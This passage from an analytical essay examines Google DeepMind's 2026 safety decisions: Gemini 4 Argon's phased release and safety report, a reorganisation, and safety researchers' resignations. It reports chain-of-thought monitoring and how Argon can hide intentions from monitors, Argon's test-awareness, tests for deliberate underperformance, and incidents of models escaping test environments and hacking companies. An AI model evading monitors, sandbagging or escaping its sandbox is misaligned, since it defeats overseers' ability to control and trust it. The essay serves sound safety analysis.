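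Progress in 2026 gives mixed support to Shah's view that improvement is smooth. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, using a method that the alignment team helped develop partly to detect acceleration in AI progress. A Google model from June 2025 scores 145, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153, and the best model now scores 173. Gemini 3 Pro has fallen to 55th of 240. That is fast progress, but the index shows no single enormous leap.

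Individual skills have changed much more abruptly:

| Benchmark | Google's June 2025 model | Gemini 3 Pro | Best score since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's overall index | 145 | 153 | 173 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 5% | 31% | 95% |
| Remote Labor Index (paid freelance projects) | 1% | 1% | 41% |

On the freelance projects, Gemini 3 Pro did no better than its predecessor, so someone looking only at those two scores would have had no reason to expect the later rise. The increase from 1 to 41 per cent may have come in many smaller steps by other models, so the table does not prove that any one release made a dangerous leap. It does show that a general index can rise steadily while a particular skill goes from almost useless to fairly reliable within about a year. Dangerous abilities are also particular skills, so they could improve in the same way.

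Under version 3.1, Google staff decide whether to reassess an updated model by looking at its origin, its size and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the early warning evaluations. If they skip these, they could miss a model that has improved sharply at one kind of attack but whose general scores haven't risen enough to prompt a full assessment. Running the light tests on every update would guard against this and wouldn't take long.

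The cyber results also show how hard it can be to measure gradual progress. The older challenges were nearly too easy for Gemini 3 Pro, and it could not finish any of the newer ones. Scores near the top or bottom of a scale are a poor measure of how much room is left, so they can stay at zero for several models and then rise quickly, even if the underlying ability grows smoothly.

Shah accepts that progress could become much faster if AI systems begin to do most AI research. He expects progress to stay smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, but not over calendar time. A month-old test would then be much less reassuring than it was in 2025. Version 1.0 partly allowed for this by measuring the interval between tests in effective compute, which would have required Google to test more often as progress accelerated. The current version leaves Google to judge how to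 adjust the interval.

He argued more convincingly that misaligned models can do more damage inside Google, where they may have wide permissions, than in a public chatbot that has no access to its own weights. A test just before launch comes too late to address that danger, because staff may already have used the model for weeks. Version 3.1 covers sensitive internal uses once a model has reached the relevant level, but it sets no deadline for finding out whether it has. The only fixed deadline for a full assessment is the first external release.

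Google can also correct some mistakes after a launch. Because it runs Gemini on its own computers, it can add filters, restrict access or withdraw a model, so testing late is less harmful than it would be for an open model that anyone can download. But it cannot take back instructions that an attacker has already received. Testing during development, followed by a short check of the final version, would address most of Shah's concern about rushed work and still let Google act before launch. Google did roughly this when it tested Gemini 3 Pro for weapons risks.

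## The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro and the limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

In 2026 Google held back two flagship models. It promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, postponed it, and abandoned it in September. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but most customers had to wait another two weeks. Employees blamed the delay of 3.5 Pro largely on its poor performance at programming, while Google gave safety as the reason for delaying Argon's wider release. None of the reporting on Gemini 3.5 Pro mentions an objection from safety researchers. Argon's safeguards include methods that the alignment team has worked on, but it is unclear who proposed limiting access to the model.

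### How Google postponed and then dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro

On 19 May, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and wrote that it was already using 3.5 Pro internally and looked "forward to rolling it out next month". The model had still not been released in July, when Bloomberg reported on the delay, according to Search Engine Journal's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*. Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its programming, but a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the results were disappointing.

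Reuters gave a similar explanation in August, citing two people who said Google had delayed its new flagship by two months because internal tests showed it lagging behind rivals in areas such as coding. Reuters did not name the model, but the dates fit Gemini 3.5 Pro. In September, Google said it no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to The News' *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

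These explanations come from anonymous sources. Google's public comments were vaguer. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and "shipping quickly across a wide range of models". But Pichai had already said in May that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, where an agent carries out programming tasks itself. He thought this was partly because Google lacked the kind of coding product that gives its competitors useful data. His remarks confirm the weakness, but not that it caused the delay.

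Coverage of the delay mentions safety only indirectly. Android Authority's *Google's next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026) says Google was also discussing model testing and safety standards with the US government. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* describes these discussions as work Google was doing before the release. Neither article says the talks delayed the model or that a safety test had gone badly.

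The attempt to fix the model's programming in June fits the coding explanation, and no comparable event supports a safety explanation. There could still have been a safety objection that frustrated employees didn't know about or regarded as bureaucracy. Bloomberg's sources complained about the many layers of stakeholders involved in preparing a model for release, and some of these could have been safety reviewers.

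The delay didn't necessarily help the safety staff either. It gave them more time, but the model they had to test was changing. If the new data went into post-training, where Shah thinks small changes can greatly affect behaviour, the staff could have learned little about the new version from tests of the earlier one.

Google accepted this delay despite pressure to go faster. Reuters reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of employees at an April town hall to speed up. Google was evidently willing to hold back a flagship model that performed poorly. Argon is a better test of how much safety matters in a launch decision, because Google thought it performed well.

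### Two weeks of limited access to Argon

Google reported that Argon scored 77.9 per cent on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and called this the best result so far. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Argon the same overall score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon's introductory price per token was a fifth of Astra's. Google had trailed its rivals for months, so it had an obvious commercial reason to sell Argon widely and quickly.

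Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over Google DeepMind in August, announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon: our next era of frontier intelligence* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). He wrote that safely releasing capabilities at this level required a phased approach, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur, citing the news agency AFP. Google said it would voluntarily give the US government access first. It also gave Argon to members of its Fairwind Program, which supplies governments and trusted partners with its most advanced cybersecurity models.

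Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google planned to give Fairwind's cyber defenders and its own internal teams a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. A model that refuses to look for software flaws is of little use to people trying to fix them. The phased release let Google choose who got Argon's most dangerous abilities and gave defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. For example, Google said that the security company Wiz had used Argon to find a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier leading models had missed.

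Google continued to adjust the guardrails for users outside the limited release. It said that internal and external red teams had already tested its safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's engineers were also using Argon. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* mentions debugging, large changes to existing code, and a team of Argon agents that reduced memory use across Google's data centres. Limiting outside access did not reduce the risks of this internal work, where Shah thinks a misaligned model could do more damage than in a public chatbot.

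On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon: Built to solve your hardest problems*. The page's title described the model as "now available for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that users of the free version of Gemini still could not get it.

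Two hours after Kavukcuoglu's post, Google published a companion article, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, a specialist in computer security (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Dragan was still speaking publicly for Gemini's safety work two months after the leadership changes. Her authorship does not show whether she recommended the phased release or only explained Kavukcuoglu's decision. A Google spokesperson told Reuters in August that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind.

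Google handled disclosure better than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Argon's card 13 October, the day of the general release, and Google published a full safety report the same month. But Fairwind's members were receiving the model from 30 September, before the report was out. Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Giving outsiders a version without cyber guardrails seems to count as an external release, unless Google used the framework's exemption for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers.

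### The three thresholds in the safety report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages, compared with 14 for the model card. Google found a significant increase in ability over earlier Gemini models. It could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three of the framework's thresholds:

| Threshold | Type of level | Danger it describes |
|---|---|---|
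| Cyber uplift, level 1 | Critical | Significant help to people planning high-impact cyberattacks |
| Weapons uplift, level 1, for biological information | Critical | Information that could help someone cause severe biological harm |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | An ability to undermine or evade human oversight |

Whether Argon was only approaching a critical level or might already have reached one could affect how strict a review it had to pass. A model that might already be at a critical level, as Google first judged Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, needs a safety case, whereas one that is only approaching the level might need only a response plan. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Mowshowitz quotes the word "approaching" from the report's summary, but he describes the model card as unable to rule out that Argon had reached the thresholds themselves.

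The third threshold is the one most closely connected to the alignment team. The team's tests of stealth and situational awareness had no formal role in the decision to release Gemini 3 Pro. Less than six months after Google began using this threshold in launch decisions, it could not say with confidence that Argon was well below it. Misalignment research had therefore become relevant to approving a product, even if it didn't change the decision.

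Google also commissioned independent tests, and the report has separate sections on those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Another section covers whether Argon recognised the weapons tests or deliberately did badly on them, which would have made it look safer than it was.

Google found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the whole process. This is compatible with Google's claim, reported by Digital Trends, that Argon had raised code submissions by agents inside the company by more than 35 per cent. Researchers also have to choose problems, wait for experiments and interpret the results, so producing code faster need not speed up research by the same amount. The finding also suggests that Argon is not yet the kind of model the alignment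 team is preparing for, which could greatly speed up AI research.

Google said it had expanded its reporting because models were advancing quickly and their risks called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". It was now giving accountability as a reason in itself, a kind of argument Shah had resisted in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Mowshowitz, who had complained about the reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, welcomed the greater length.

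Mowshowitz was less pleased with the contents. He often could not tell what a score meant, and he accused Google of choosing whichever older model made Argon look better in each comparison. He thought this was clearest for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. He also worried about the growing use of holistic assessments, in which staff judge many test results together. These work if the staff want to find problems, but they give outsiders little protection if the staff want to approve the launch. Even so, he found Google's practical decisions reasonable so far and did not consider Argon alarmingly dangerous.

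### Alignment research in Argon's safeguards

As safeguards, Google filters Argon's training data and uses SFT and RL to shape the model's behaviour. While Argon runs, classifiers check for misuse and monitors inspect its reasoning. After launch, staff look for abuse and can take action against accounts. Mowshowitz notes that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets.

The classifiers include "introspection probes". These very probably descend from the activation probes that Kramár and colleagues helped bring to Gemini, since the Google workstream that put those probes into production was called Gemini Introspection. If so, at least one product of the alignment team's research was still protecting Gemini in October 2026. But Google lists the probes alongside several other kinds of filter and doesn't say how much each contributes.

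Google has also adopted AI control, the approach Shah had expected it to rely on, as a second line of defence to limit the damage if alignment training fails. Monitors check Argon's chain of thought and actions, and can alert a dedicated response team. Help Net Security reports that they can also stop the model when necessary. Google calls chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques and says that, to keep it working, "we avoid training directly against our monitors".

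Google also says that it avoids using the monitors' outputs as a training signal, though "avoids" leaves room for exceptions. In July, Shah and Farquhar did not claim such a rule for Gemini. Google's statement is the clearest public sign that the case for readable reasoning has affected how it trains its models, as well as how it tests them. The rule closely matches advice that the alignment team and others, including OpenAI, published in 2025. Google does use the monitors' findings to fix weaknesses in its training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

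The tests of Argon give some support to the team's argument that difficult tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Argon's reasoning is readable by default. He says Argon can often hide its intentions from a monitor when it has a reason to, but hiding them makes it worse at hard tasks. A monitor is therefore more likely to catch a complicated plan than a simple bad action.

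Argon is also much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested. Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on whether this changes its behaviour. In one passage he quotes, Argon reasons that if it hijacked a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. It then tells itself not to hijack the compiler. This is only partly reassuring, because Argon might reason differently if it thought nobody was studying it. The behavioural tests that Shah wants before every launch become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

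### Competing explanations for the limited release

Kavukcuoglu's explanation fits Google's assessment of cyber risk. Google doubted that Argon was safely below the critical level for cyberattacks, gave it to defenders first, and worked on the guardrails before selling it more widely. The other two thresholds explain the limited release less well. Fairwind selects people who defend computer systems, which has little to do with biological information. Choosing trustworthy customers also does little to stop a model from evading oversight by itself, although fewer customers would mean fewer copies running. The restriction was designed mainly to prevent misuse, so Google probably didn't impose it because of misalignment, the alignment team's main concern.

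Pressure from the US government may have contributed. Google wrote that it was "actively engaged" in the government's voluntary process for access to unreleased models. The Indian Express suggests that Google wanted to avoid a standoff like Anthropic's with the government over its Mythos models. This is the newspaper's interpretation, but it is plausible because a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary process when the government can harm it in other ways. Google had been discussing tests and standards with the government since at least July, so the process was not new when Argon was ready.

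The White House accord is less likely to have been the cause. Pichai and other technology executives signed its voluntary safety commitments with President Trump on 29 September, one day before Google announced Argon. Google could not have organised outside red teams and early testers in a day. But it probably knew the accord was coming, and the signing may have affected when and how it presented its plans.

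Anthropic had already limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations, as 24ur notes. After a leading company does this, a rival can too without looking timid, and may even benefit because a restricted release suggests a powerful model. This precedent made Google's choice easier, but it doesn't show whether Google would have chosen differently without it.

Another possible influence was an accident during testing. According to Engadget, The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had escaped their test environment and hacked three companies. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident in July. Engadget mentions the Gemini incident just after describing Google's measures to prevent Argon from acting without a user's instructions, but does not claim that the incident led to the measures.

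Limiting Argon to trusted customers would have been an odd response to that accident, which happened in a test and involved no customer misuse. More secure test environments and monitors that can stop an agent would address the problem directly, and Google describes work on both for Argon. Mowshowitz thinks securing training environments also matters for alignment, because a model that finds a weakness in one may be rewarded for exploiting it and learn to misbehave. The incident could therefore have strengthened the case for the alignment team's work inside Google, even if it had little to do with who got Argon first.

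Argon's phased release may also have an ordinary commercial explanation, a shortage of chips, although no source gives this as a reason. Reuters reported that Google was short of the chips it uses to train and run AI models, and Pichai had told investors in July that the company was expanding its supply. Starting with a small group and then adding paying customers would have eased demand on those chips. A shortage would also fit the continued exclusion of free users in October.

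The most likely explanation is Google's concern about cyberattacks and its arrangement with the government. Neither shows that a safety researcher forced a delay. If Google had kept Argon secret until it released it to the same customers on 13 October, nobody outside the company would have noticed a wait. The two weeks between the announcement and the release therefore do not measure how much time safety work added to the schedule. It could have added months before the announcement, or almost nothing.

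When Google opened Argon to paying customers, it also said it would admit hundreds of new partners to Fairwind, which would give them access to the version with specialised cyber abilities. Despite its caution with Argon, Google kept releasing new Gemini models quickly, with Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon all out by the end of November.

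## The 2026 reorganisation and the departures of safety researchers

On 5 August 2026, eight weeks before Google announced Argon, Demis Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from him. Later that month, news broke that Google was moving its AI Responsibility team into the part of the company that handles lobbying. Between June and September, three safety researchers announced that they had left. Many people outside Google took all this as a sign that safety staff were losing influence. The evidence for this is fairly good in the case of the AI Responsibility team, but much weaker for the alignment team.

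### The new chain of command

Kavukcuoglu had been Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. He now oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's developer tools. Hassabis also became chief scientist of Alphabet. He wrote in his message to staff, which Google published, that he would advise Kavukcuoglu and work with Pichai on long-term questions about AGI.

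Gemini lost its original technical leaders at about the same time. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left to start Discovery Loop, a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Another co-lead, Noam Shazeer, had gone to OpenAI in June, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. A Google spokesperson said Hassabis's and Dean's moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

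Before August, a concern from Rohin Shah went to Anca Dragan, then to the executives above her, and finally to Pichai. Google has not described the new route. It must now include Kavukcuoglu, because he runs the division and has the final say on its major decisions. Pichai is still his superior and could presumably overrule him.

The clearest loss is Hassabis's authority. Until August, someone who thought Kavukcuoglu was wrong about a launch could in principle appeal to Hassabis, who ranked above him at Google DeepMind. Reuters reported in 2025 that Hassabis had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, so he was at least willing to disagree with the company's commercial side. He can still give his opinion, but only Pichai can now reverse a decision by Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu is also responsible for Gemini's schedule and the products that depend on it, which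 gives him strong reasons to launch on time.

Less may have changed in practice. Kavukcuoglu had already been in charge of model development for more than a year, and two of Reuters' sources said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". When Shah explained the route in December 2025, he was therefore probably describing a company where Kavukcuoglu already ran Gemini. Appeals to Hassabis may have been formally possible but rare.

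The alignment team had at least one other senior supporter, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. A 2025 recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, lists him as the team's executive sponsor. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Legg in their 5 August messages, so he may still have that role. A sponsor can get a concern heard without going through the managers in between, although the post does not explain what Legg did for the team.

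The effect on safety of losing the technical co-leads is harder to judge. A proposal to change Gemini's training may now need agreement from fewer people, or it may have lost a potential supporter. Three sources told Reuters that staff under some of the departing leaders had rare freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and that Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects. None of the reporting places the alignment team in those groups.

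Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He also wrote that his main focus was Gemini's roadmap and that the division had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". When a manager asks for speed, it is harder for researchers to ask for more time to test. Argon still had a phased release and a long safety report.

Three engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing DeepMind and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. That assurance covers what researchers may study, but not whether the people who train Gemini adopt the results.

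### The AI Responsibility team's move to Global Affairs

Google planned to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people in early September to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy for the whole company. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal broke the news after reviewing the internal email that announced the move, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

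The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. The tests are directly relevant to launches, because if the team tests late or tests the wrong version, it could miss a result that would have required a safety case.

Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and limit their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, but Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions concern inside the company that the team would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the same fears about access, independence and threat detection.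 Both articles seem to rely largely on the Journal's reporting, so they do little to corroborate it.

Moving testers out of the division that builds a model can make them more independent, since their managers no longer answer for its release date. But the testers now report to Global Affairs, whose staff present Google's case to governments. A finding that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon would complicate that case. Managers who want governments to trust Gemini might therefore prefer a mild report, as might managers who want to ship it.

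The worry about access is stronger. A tester who works beside the model's builders may hear informally that they have changed the training data, and can then rerun a test, while a tester in another division depends on someone remembering to tell them. This matters most when the tests were run on an earlier version of a model, as most were for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google used the same argument in April 2024 to move teams in the opposite direction. *Building for our AI future*, which announced that reorganisation, said Google was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In 2026 Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products. Both reasons can be true, because a team may gain influence over products while losing some over models.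 It is not clear how many of the 90 people had also moved in 2024.

Helen King, who leads the team, tried to reassure her staff. She said the team's work would not change and it would keep its access to Google DeepMind, its computing infrastructure and its headcount, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. She added that publishing research outside the company would remain important and that Google would support it.

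Her assurances cover the team's resources better than its authority. They don't settle what happens if the testers want more time and Kavukcuoglu's division wants to launch, or if Global Affairs wants a finding worded more gently. It is not known whether King, who also co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, kept that position after the move. If she did, the team would still have a senior voice in reviews at Google DeepMind.

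Outsiders can check at least the promise about publication. Google published its safety report on Argon, which covers weapons risks, about six weeks after the team was due to move. That is a good early sign, but weaker evidence about access, because staff may have done much of the testing before they changed divisions.

### Where the alignment team and Gemini Safety are now

The group that moved is separate from Shah's alignment team, which none of the accounts of the transfer includes. Readers could easily confuse the two because DIGITIMES called the group an "AI safety team" in its headline. Reuters reported that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had told staff on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move into corporate Google. Neither the alignment team nor Gemini Safety fits that description.

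| Group | Position since September 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Responsibility | Global Affairs | The internal email that the Journal reviewed |
| Alignment team | Very probably still in Google DeepMind | No account of the transfer includes it, and Kavukcuoglu oversees frontier AI research there |
| Gemini Safety | Very probably still in Google DeepMind | Google's job advertisements of June 2026 place it there, and Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development |

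Google does not appear to have published either team's reporting line since August, so it is unclear whether Shah still reports to Dragan or who Dragan reports to. But the researchers who could change Gemini's weights seem to have stayed in the same division as the people who train it. The transfer affected a group that assesses finished or nearly finished models, so any harm would probably be to testing and disclosure, not post-training.

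The reorganisation could still make the alignment team's work a little harder. Both groups contribute to the safety reports, so the evidence for a single launch decision now probably comes from two divisions with different heads.

### Why Josh Engels left

Josh Engels left the alignment team in late August and announced it on X on 12 September. He had studied which stages of post-training give Gemini its safety properties and helped design the probes against misuse. He joined METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities.

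He wrote that he had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and left because "of how high I think the stakes are right now", according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He saw a "terrifying chance" that AI systems would cause immense harm within five years. He could not give an exact probability, but thought it was high enough to make this the most important problem in the world. He wanted companies to pace their work so that AI systems do not become more capable faster than researchers learn to align them. He also wanted a better understanding of how aligned current systems are.

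His particular concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He thought that a safe version could bring large benefits but that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he cited cases in which models had allegedly cooperated with one another, hacked organisations, hidden their actions and manipulated people. He worried that systems which behave this way are not safe enough to start improving themselves, though he did not consider the individual cases major threats.

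In the passages that these outlets quote, Engels doesn't discuss his influence over Gemini or say whether Google used or ignored his research. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so he evidently wasn't looking for an AI company that would listen to him more.

At METR, Engels plans to study where in training misalignment comes from, whether current safeguards are sufficient, and whether researchers are on track to solve alignment. The first topic is close to his work at Google, where he could use Gemini's unreleased checkpoints and training data. He may have given up that access for the freedom to study several companies and publish what he finds. METR can sometimes get unusual access too. With Redwood Research, it analysed more than 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, from the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Shah wants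 outside auditors to do detailed work of this kind, so Engels may still agree with him about who should check the companies, despite leaving his team.

Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation on 14 September. He wrote that he had witnessed AI development "first hand" at Google and was extremely concerned about where the technology was heading by default. He asked AI companies to slow their race, be more open and coordinate with one another. The published parts of his statement give no example of a decision about Gemini that he opposed.

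Whatever the reasons for the departures, the alignment team lost people, including one who had studied Gemini's post-training closely. Google can hire other good researchers, but they need time to learn how Gemini's training works and whom to persuade.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, who had taken part in the work on steering vectors, resigned for a different reason. Turner left on 9 June, two months before the reorganisation, because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. The deal allows the US military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Nolan.

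*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes the months Turner spent trying to prevent the deal. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, which in his view would leave no restriction on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Turner expected Google to agree, so he wrote a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language and an oversight system. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but Turner never heard back from the senior staff.

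Turner also tried to persuade Jeff Dean to use his standing in the company. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner wanted him to threaten to resign. Dean and Hassabis had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google signed the contract anyway, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. He writes that Google never announced the deal internally.

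Turner asks "What steering?" of people who stay in order to steer their employer. He doubts that ethics-minded staff who could not get one binding provision on such a clear issue could get one on anything else. He concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve, and eventually laws.

Some of Turner's account is inference. He thinks Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat from someone so important would have produced better terms. He was not present when executives negotiated, and he concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Dean left in August. In a comment under the forum version of his essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner welcomed this as Dean honouring his pledge, whether or not the contract was the reason. According to Axios, Dean told The New York Times that leaving a public company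 gave him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries.

In another case, an internal objection seems to have worked. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner's essay therefore shows only that staff lost one very large dispute.

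The military contract is also weak evidence of how much researchers influence post-training. Turner needed Google's top executives to refuse a powerful government that had just punished a competitor for refusing, whereas a researcher who wants to add a safety dataset to Gemini mainly has to persuade the post-training leads.

Press reports in April described a contract clause that requires Google to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks. If the reports are accurate, the contract, which the alignment team did not negotiate, could weaken model safeguards that the team helped build, at least for the government's use.

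The essay is most useful on what happens when executives have heard a warning and still want to go ahead, a question Shah left open in his interview. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter to Pichai against the deal. Their advice did not prevail against strong commercial and political pressure. Google had also removed its ban on weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles in February 2025, which fits Shah's view of written promises. Like Shah, Turner wants outside auditors, but he has less faith in well-informed people inside the company.

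### How much to infer from resignations

A resignation is evidence that a team lacks influence only if researchers are more likely to leave teams that lack it. Engels's stated reasons for leaving would apply almost equally if Google did whatever the alignment team asked. Even if the team controlled every detail of Gemini's training, it could not slow OpenAI or Anthropic, and he would still think the world needed more time.

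Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of researchers would leave an ignored team in a given period and 4 per cent would leave an influential one. Someone who first thought the two kinds of team equally likely should, after one particular researcher leaves, put the chance that the team is ignored at 5/(5 + 4), or about 56 per cent. A second, independent resignation would raise it to about 61 per cent. Engels and Chughtai worked in the same field at the same company and left during the same few months of alarming news, so their resignations were not independent and the second adds even less evidence. Each resignation shifts the estimate only slightly whenever the two rates are close.

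Turner's essay gives better evidence because he names a proposal, the people who received it and the outcome. A comparable account of a rejected change to Gemini's post-training would be very informative, but no former member of the alignment team appears to have published one. Former employees may owe Google confidentiality or want to protect their friends there, so their silence doesn't prove that Google accepted most proposals.

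People who stay have reasons to present their employer favourably, but they may also know more about what has changed since others left. Shah is less alarmed than Engels and expects researchers to see problems coming, according to Wiblin's summary of his conversation with Shah. But they recorded it nine months before these resignations, and Shah could have become more worried since.

Others have stayed and objected openly. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the restrictions in the Pentagon contract "meaningless weasel words". A group of DeepMind employees in London began campaigning for a union in May, partly to regain some influence over such decisions. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service. Some people still working at AI companies share Engels's wish for more time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,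 writes in his newsletter that about 1,337 people at these companies, including Google DeepMind, signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress.

Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Engels or Chughtai. Before either announced his departure, a spokesperson told Nolan that talented people regularly move between technology companies and that Google was trying to attract those who share DeepMind's mission. That fairly describes many of the year's departures, including engineers who joined competitors before those companies went public. It doesn't fit Turner, who wrote that he had no new job, or Engels, who had turned down two of those competitors.
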